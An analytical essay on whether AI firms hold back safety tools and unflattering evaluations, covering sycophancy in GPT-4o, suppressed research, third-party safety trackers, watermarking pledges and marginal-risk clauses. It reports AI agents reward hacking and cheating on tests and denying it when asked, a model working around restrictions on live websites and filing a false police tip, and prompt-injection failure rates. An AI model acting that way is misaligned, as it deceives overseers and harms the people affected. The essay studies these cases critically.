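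Being cautious about calling the police can be reasonable, even though it failed here. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content and five of their owners later attack someone. If it reported every ban, the police would receive 9,995 reports about people who never attack anyone, and some of those people could face a frightening police visit because they wrote a short story. OpenAI gave privacy as a reason for restraint, and its users care about privacy. Futurism reporter Al-Sibai wrote that people were "incensed" when the company disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might refer threats to the police. That reaction came two months after the ban, so it can't have caused the decision not to call the police, but OpenAI could have foreseen it.

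TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* describes OpenAI using human review and possible police referral for threats to others, but only safety resources for self-harm. Concern for privacy and the greater damage that an attack on other people would do to the company's reputation explain this difference better than a desire to keep users engaged. A company that cared only about engagement would have little reason to ban violent users.

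### How strong is the evidence of a commercial motive?

The Raine complaint alleges that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one that told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say OpenAI did this to keep people using the product while it competed with Google. They also say Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April.

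The timing and the growth in use are consistent with that motive but don't establish it. A company might also drop flat refusals because it wants the chatbot to listen to people in distress and guide them to help. Adam had a subscription, so each extra message used OpenAI's computing power without bringing in more money that month. Heavy use can still benefit the company later, since people who rely on a chatbot every day are less likely to cancel, and a growing audience attracts investors. Internal records of what OpenAI's staff expected from the change would be much better evidence than the change's effect on one user.

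The evidence that companies leave misuse classifiers unpublished to protect chatbot sales is very weak, and several good classifiers are free to download. Nothing public about classifiers compares to the evidence on the watermark, which includes an insider's account of the leaders' reasons and a survey in which OpenAI asked users whether they would leave. The evidence that OpenAI failed to act on serious flags is stronger, but most of it comes from lawyers suing the company, and it is better evidence of what happened than of why.

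Commercial pressure on thresholds is still likely, though perhaps weaker for self-harm, where the person at risk is also a customer, whom the company has some reason to protect. The pressure would also be hard to see from outside, because a company could give in to it by setting a classifier's threshold at 70 instead of 50, without rejecting the classifier.

The lawsuits may produce better evidence. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. If these cases or the California ones require OpenAI to hand over internal documents, the most informative would be its tests of alternative thresholds. If the documents showed that staff recommended a lower threshold and managers rejected it because people would use ChatGPT less, that would be direct evidence of withholding for commercial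 reasons. The commercial explanation would be much weaker if the managers had instead cited false alarms or advice from suicide-prevention experts.

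## Do companies hold back evaluations that make their products look bad?

If OpenAI has evaluated its classifier thresholds internally, the company decides whether outsiders see the results, unless a court orders their release. Former employees and plaintiffs' lawyers accuse OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of holding back findings that made their products look bad. But AI companies have also published embarrassing results, in one case within a day.

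### What a company can keep to itself

A company can withhold a test's questions, method or results, or decide not to run the test. Without the questions, outsiders can't try the test on another model or judge whether it was too easy.

Readers can't tell what a score means unless they know how the test was run. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of failing at least once over 15 different attacks, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had only about a 17% chance, since 0.83^15 is about 0.06. A company reporting on its own model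 would have good reason to publish the 17% instead of the 94.3%.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, and its maker tests it on ten separate batches of 50 tasks. By chance alone, the batch with the least cheating will show a rate of about 4% on average. If the company publishes only that batch, readers will think the model cheats less than half as often as it does, and they can't correct the error without knowing about the other nine.

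Deciding not to run an evaluation leaves the least evidence. There is no result to leak, and the company can truthfully say it knows of no problem.

### The sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered ChatGPT's users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

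On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes four kinds of checks before a launch. Automated tests cover skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Experts talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Safety evaluations mostly test whether the model gives help that a malicious user might seek. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new model, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

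OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a launch test. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated and A/B test results over the judgment of its human testers.

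If this account is right, OpenAI lacked a test for the problem and discounted the one kind of evidence that hinted at it, rather than hiding a bad result. But commercial incentives may help explain why it lacked that test. An A/B test shows whether people like a model, which a company needs to know to keep its customers, and people often like flattery. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A company can end up with many tests of what pleases its customers and few of what harms them without anyone deciding to conceal anything.

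The account comes from the company at fault, but it includes details that OpenAI had little reason to invent. For example, OpenAI said that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches and to add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI may have rushed safety testing even before this. Unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2024) said that it gave staff nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before the model's original launch that year.

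### Unwelcome research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies also study how their products affect users and the economy. They can have the same reasons to keep these studies private as they do for tests of a model.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, whose parting message accused the team of moving away from real research, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, other insiders said the company preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

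OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to WIRED, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Shortly after Cunningham left, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. An employee could take that as a request for more practical work or as a hint to avoid bad news.

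The allegation is credible because Cunningham quit over it and four sources spoke to WIRED. But it describes a general reluctance, which is harder to verify than a decision to block a particular study. The likely motive also differs from the one behind the watermark. Few subscribers would leave ChatGPT over a paper on unemployment, but such a paper could make governments more willing to regulate or tax the company.

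The allegations against Google DeepMind are more specific. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals, and the company could delay certain papers for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

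When AI companies withhold research, they are often protecting trade secrets, since a paper on a better way to train models helps rivals copy it. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models performed worse. Such a comparison need not reveal how the models were built, so embarrassment is a better explanation than trade secrecy.

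The researchers said DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a desire to look good doesn't easily explain. Its managers may have feared that OpenAI would retaliate. If so, the two rivals were sparing each other criticism that could have been useful to the public. Or the managers may have wanted OpenAI to fix the flaws first. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy.

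Google also delayed publishing safety results for a model that people were already using. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", so at least some results existed. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. That August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust because it had pledged to publish such information (Fortune, 2025). The delay was short, but much of the press coverage of a model appears in its first days.

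### Meta's Facebook study

The most detailed allegations about unwelcome findings concern Meta's social networks. US school districts suing the company allege that it stopped a study because of the results. In the 2020 study, code-named Mercury, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Insurance Journal (2025).

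The school districts allege that Meta then ended the work without publishing it, and that staff blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee privately insisted the findings were valid, according to Shepparton News. TechSpot reports that staff compared Meta's conduct with the tobacco industry's in internal discussions.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Mercury began with a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that the pilot failed (quoted in Legal Reader). People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that it makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better without it and report that they do.

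This is a sound scientific objection, and the internal remark about the media narrative may have been a blunt way of making it. It justifies doubting the result, but Meta could still have published the study and explained the weakness. If the company published flattering studies with the same flaw, its concern about method was probably a pretext.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. The Mercury findings quoted above don't prove that statement false, because they are not specifically about teenage girls, but Congress would probably have wanted to see them. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed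 research on harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

AI companies could learn the wrong lesson from these cases and stop commissioning such studies. Outsiders know about Mercury because Meta ran the study and a court case made its records public. An executive who wants to avoid the same trouble could instead publish such findings promptly.

### Embarrassing results that companies published

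When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each gave a rival the chance to embarrass it, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to rank OpenAI's o3 above its own models on alignment. A company has less control over the questions asked and the results reported when a rival runs the tests. But the models were already public, and the companies may have been more tactful because each knew the other would be writing about its products.

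In October 2025 Anthropic also released Petri, free auditing software in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. Anyone with access to Claude can use Petri to look for faults that Anthropic missed or left out.

Anthropic's less flattering *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After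 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The affected agencies could have discovered some of these actions themselves, so Anthropic may have had less to lose by disclosing them first.

OpenAI disclosed one worrying result quickly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, its term for hacking ability that could cause severe harm. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. However, such a warning also advertises how capable the model is.

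When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also published a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This is useful information, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish an improvement. The August announcement is better evidence of openness because it could have delayed a product.

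Some results that companies publish reveal more to competitors than to customers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

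Kaplan's article also shows how much a model's ranking can depend on which measure a company publishes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and its o3 about 0.902, so GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. But on Anthropic's index of overall capability, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the trends but not the figures. This makes the data less useful to rivals and probably easier to share.

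Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to information about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible for details of AI research, but outsiders can't check whether any of the missing evidence was merely embarrassing.

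METR was at least allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. A report that discloses this is much better than one that omits the same evidence without saying so. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If these evaluators can see which tests the company runs, the company will find it much harder to publish only the flattering results.

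### Why secret questions don't require secret results

Companies have a good reason to keep test questions private. If a question and its answer appear online, a later model may be trained on them and repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of the kind on a test, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, rather than 50%. A safety test can fail in the same way if a model learns to recognise the questions and behaves well only on those.

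SWE-bench Verified, a prominent example, asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects, so both the problems and the human solutions are online. OpenAI, which helped create this version, said in February 2026 that the test no longer measured progress usefully. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

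The leaked problems are a reason to keep a test private, but the faulty checks are a reason to publish it, because outsiders can find such errors only if they can see the questions and how the answers are marked. A private test can give misleading scores for years if its owner doesn't notice a mistake or doesn't want to correct it.

Neither problem justifies hiding results, because a model can't learn a test's answers from its score. Scores can be public while the questions stay secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, is an example. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and says it publishes every result.

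*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an AI agent uses one to cheat. Efroni released all the tasks and the records of what each agent did, so anyone can check the scores, but future models may learn to recognise the planted loopholes. A company could allow some outside checking and still reduce this risk by showing its current questions to independent auditors and publishing old ones when it replaces them.

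Some results need more care because a full transcript of a successful attack on a chatbot reveals the question used and may help someone repeat the attack. But a company can leave out such details and still publish the success rate.

### When someone else runs the test

A company that chooses which scores to publish benefits when buyers don't know which tests it has run. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers value a silent company's product at the average score of all silent companies. If buyers know that every company has a score, the companies above 50 publish theirs, and buyers infer that the silent ones average 25. Those above 25 then publish too, and so on until almost no company is silent.

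But if half the companies have never run the test and buyers can't tell which, some bad results stay hidden. A company that scores 30 can stay silent and look the same as one that hasn't tested. Companies that have tested prefer to say nothing if they score below about 41. If buyers know that 90% have tested, that cutoff falls to 24. If an outside tester publishes a score for every model, companies no longer have the choice.

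Gray Swan's tracker does this for 17 safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing its task properly. For instance, one agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

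| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test isn't precise enough to distinguish models with similar rates. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. InternetUA notes that before the tracker, most public safety data came from the developers. A company whose model cheated in most runs had little reason to publicise it.

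Public bodies can also publish evaluations that make AI products look bad. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but it is too early to tell whether it will. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google released them before the tracker appeared. The improvement may reflect what customers already wanted, since a business gains nothing from an agent that pretends to finish its work. Public scores may do less to reduce faults that customers enjoy, such as sycophancy, though Gray Swan now tests for that too.

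Outside testers have their own conflicts of interest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates. This overlap isn't evidence of bias, and Google's models did best on prompt injection. But the questions are private, so readers have to trust Gray Swan much as they would otherwise have to trust a developer. Several trackers with different funders would be more convincing than one.

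User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, including 328 of sycophancy and 121 rated severe. The reports are unverified, an AI model sorted them, and popular products will attract more complaints than obscure ones, so the reports are a poor basis for ranking companies. They could still help testers decide what to measure next.

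Neither kind of tracker can replace the research that OpenAI's economists and Meta's scientists were doing. An outsider can buy access to a model and measure how often it cheats or flatters, but studying whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or puts them out of work requires months of records from real users. The companies hold most of those records, so they can still prevent many unwelcome findings by refusing to share them.

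## Can voluntary commitments and shared standards solve it?

AI companies have already promised to publish some of what they know. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Among other things, they promised to report safety evaluations for major new models and to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. Because rivals made these promises together and in public, they resemble the joint announcement that can be enough for players to cooperate in an assurance game. The companies' later conduct is therefore some evidence of how much such announcements achieve.

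### What the companies promised the White House

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content", along with tools that would let people check whether a picture or recording came from their systems. The clause does not cover text, which some of the press missed. DW's *AI* listed text among the things the companies would mark, although it also quoted an official who mentioned only audio and visual content.

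The document doesn't explain why it leaves out text. The only reason may be that faked photographs and voices were a prominent worry in 2023. But the omission also meant the companies didn't have to commit to the watermark most likely to drive customers away. OpenAI's text watermark was reportedly ready at about this time, and the company could meet the exact terms of its provenance promise without ever using it.

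Other wording made the promise easier to keep. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, which excluded the chatbots and image generators people were using that summer. Companies had to mark content only from systems they introduced after developing a watermark, and they had no deadline for developing one. They could also omit the results of dangerous-capability tests from their reports if publishing them would be irresponsible.

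Later pledges had similar gaps. In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord on deceptive election content at the Munich Security Conference, which again covered only audio, video and images. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company decides when that exception applies. Even so, critics can hold a company to a loose promise. When Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, British lawmakers could accuse it of breaking the Seoul pledge.

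### Did they keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 signatories. They accepted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a "no" means they found no adequate public evidence. A company may have done the work without saying so. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

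The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

The companies scored higher on provenance than on any other commitment, averaging 92%. Half of the signatories raised that average because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%, or about 96% without Apple, which scored zero. OpenAI received full marks for watermarking, although it has the best-known unused watermark, which is for text. The scoring was fair because the pledge didn't mention text.

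Companies also disclosed most readily the information that helps them sell their products. Every signatory described what its models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the testing commitment, and even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

These scores don't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would require knowing what each company would have done anyway. The researchers also criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments, and suggest that companies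 publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they did about each one.

Companies still sign voluntary pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

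### What an audit of 50 image generators found

A company's disclosures can differ from what its product does. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators directly. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the files' metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could obtain, and searched each product's documentation and code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the generators (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images.

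| Kind of generator | Number tested | Marked images | Marked only some images | Visible label that users can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Built on other companies' models, by paid access or similar | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sold under the company's own brand, with the model undisclosed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

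The 38% is a share of products, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. The share of all AI images that carried a mark was probably higher, because the large companies mostly marked theirs. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret.

All five generators that signatories of the White House commitments ran under their own names (ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, Bing and Stability AI's DreamStudio) marked their images. But among companies that had built their own models without signing, four out of six also did, including Midjourney and xAI. These numbers are too small to measure the effect of signing, but they suggest that a company's size and its control over the model mattered at least as much.

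OpenAI and Stability AI marked images in their own products, but many other apps that ran on their models produced images without a detectable mark. A promise by a few model developers to mark images therefore doesn't cover everyone who uses their models, unless the developers build the mark into the model or require their business customers to keep it.

Visible labels were much rarer. Nine generators put one on the deepfake, and five of those let the user remove it, in some cases by buying a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies avoid visible labels because the labels affect the user's experience, not because they are expensive or difficult to add. The sale of label removal is evidence that some customers will pay to avoid a mark, at least a visible one.

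### How a shared standard makes marking cheaper

Companies can also cooperate by using the same technology, without promising each other anything. C2PA, the open standard for signed metadata, works roughly like this. The image generator writes a record of how it made the picture, calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the image data, and then signs both with a secret key. Anyone's software can then check the signature against a list of trusted signers and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the picture without adding a new signed record, the two hashes won't match.

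A common format reduces the amount of software needed. Suppose ten AI companies want ten social networks to recognise their images. If each AI company used its own format, the networks would have to build 100 readers in total. With a common format, each AI company builds one writer and each network builds one reader, for a total of 20 pieces of software. A new company or network can then join by building one more. Each AI company also gains more from marking its images as others adopt the standard.

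OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. In 2026 it met the requirements of C2PA's conformance programme, which gives other platforms a trusted way to read and pass on its metadata. Because screenshots strip that metadata, OpenAI also added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API on 19 May 2026. It opened its public checker the same day and extended both the watermark and the checker to audio in July.

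OpenAI had already developed its own audio watermark, so it probably could have built one for images too. Instead it used Google's SynthID, which others already supported, and so helped make it a standard. The drawback is that OpenAI depends on a competitor, because Google controls SynthID, whereas C2PA belongs to a group that includes camera makers and news organisations.

Other companies have followed. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as SynthID partners alongside OpenAI. This is a real change for Apple, which scored zero on provenance at the end of 2024. By August 2026, Meta was also combining C2PA metadata with an image watermark, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. However, Google published its list of partners nine days before the EU's marking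 duty took effect, so the law may explain much of this adoption.

Companies that share a watermark also don't necessarily share a detector. OpenAI's checker looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, doesn't cover images from other companies' tools. If it finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, so a journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several checkers, even though several companies use the same watermarking technology. OpenAI said in May that it would support efforts to make checking work across companies in the following months.

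### Why images moved first

OpenAI, Google, Adobe and others were marking images by early 2025, more than a year before EU law required it. That law, the AI Act, was adopted in 2024 and covers text as well as images, so the approaching deadline can't explain why most companies marked images early and left text until the last moment.

Technical reliability only partly explains which media the companies agreed to mark. Text watermarks are fragile, but so are some audio watermarks. When Nemecek and colleagues changed the speed of five marked recordings and added noise to them, a detector for Meta's audio watermark recognised only one of the ten altered versions. In a similar test on video, detection succeeded nine times out of ten. The audio test was very small and covered only one method. But the companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would mark audio, so they evidently didn't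 regard fragility as a reason to exclude a whole medium.

Any large developer could have adapted SynthID-Text from 2024 on, so the lack of a shared method doesn't explain the delay either. OpenAI later adopted Google's watermark for images and audio but built its own, textGrain, for text. C2PA did give images a head start, because cameras and editing software already used metadata and image files have room for it.

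Commercial incentives fit the pattern better. As Rijsbosch and colleagues note, many of the companies that marked images also run social networks, search engines or design platforms, and marks help them keep those services from filling up with unlabelled AI pictures. A student's essay goes to a teacher, so marking it helps the company's other products much less. Image marks also interfered with fewer of the things customers wanted to do. Even with images, companies mostly chose marks that customers wouldn't notice. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used machine-readable marks, but only two used visible labels.

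Shared standards reduce the expense of making and reading a mark, but not the loss of customers who object to it. They therefore help most where companies are already fairly willing to use one.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI says it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective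 than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The argument rests on marginal risk, the harm a company adds to what would happen anyway. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a strict safeguard on ChatGPT prevents little harm and still inconveniences honest users. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them.

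Suppose three companies sell similar models, and the first drops its safeguards, which leads to 20 attacks a year. If the second follows, it adds only 3 attacks, because most criminals are already using the first company's model. The third adds 1. The second and third companies can both truthfully say they made little difference. But if the first company restores its safeguards, the attackers can move to the other two, and the number of attacks may hardly fall. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival reduces this danger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the promise's conditions.

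Such clauses can also discourage a company from relaxing its safeguards, because being the most permissive will win it fewer customers if its rivals respond in kind. For this to work, companies have to make clear in advance that they will respond, and they have to be able to see each other's safeguards. If they can't, a company may wrongly believe that a competitor has relaxed its safeguards and relax its own in response, starting a decline that nobody wanted.

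Anthropic has changed its policy for a similar reason. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) calls this a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

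The argument is reasonable for a pause, which could make a company lose its place among the leading developers. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. The argument is weaker for most safety tools, because a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs won't make a company fall behind.

Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. The company says it will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its competitors do. It treats its most demanding recommendations as goals for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. Some of its other commitments apply only when it is confident other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. These work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, because they would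 raise Anthropic's safeguards when rivals raise theirs. They could help in an assurance game, provided the companies can check on each other.

The EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, discussed marginal-risk clauses on 17 July 2026 with AI companies that had signed a voluntary code on complying with those rules. The Office said a company could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account. On this reading, a company can't relax its safeguards merely because a competitor is winning customers with a looser model. But neither account defines "exceptional", so the reading will have little force until the Office applies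 it to a real case.

### When carmakers agreed about smog

Rivals can use an agreement on safety tools to delay them instead of adopting them. On 10 January 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the US Department of Justice accused the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of agreeing to delay pollution controls.

According to the government, the carmakers agreed from 1953 not to compete in developing and installing devices that reduce exhaust and other fumes. In 1955 they signed a deal to share their patents on such devices without royalties, which left each carmaker with less to gain from inventing one. The government also alleged that they agreed on when to install the devices, so that none could embarrass the others by going first. They allegedly waited until the 1963 models to install a simple device for crankcase fumes nationwide,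 though cars sold in California already had it.

Independent device makers upset the alleged plan for exhaust controls. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't install the controls before the 1967 models. But state law required them on new cars about a year after a state board approved two devices. In June 1964 the board approved four, all from outside companies. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the requirement on their 1966 models, mostly by modifying their own engines. The outside companies sold the carmakers few devices, but they had shown that the requirement could be met.

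The carmakers denied breaking the law, and the case never went to trial, so the detailed allegations against them remain unproven. In October 1969 a court approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, in which the companies admitted no guilt. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, required them to license the patents covered by the 1955 deal to anyone without royalties, and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators. Several cities and states had objected to the settlement because they wanted a trial to bring out the evidence.

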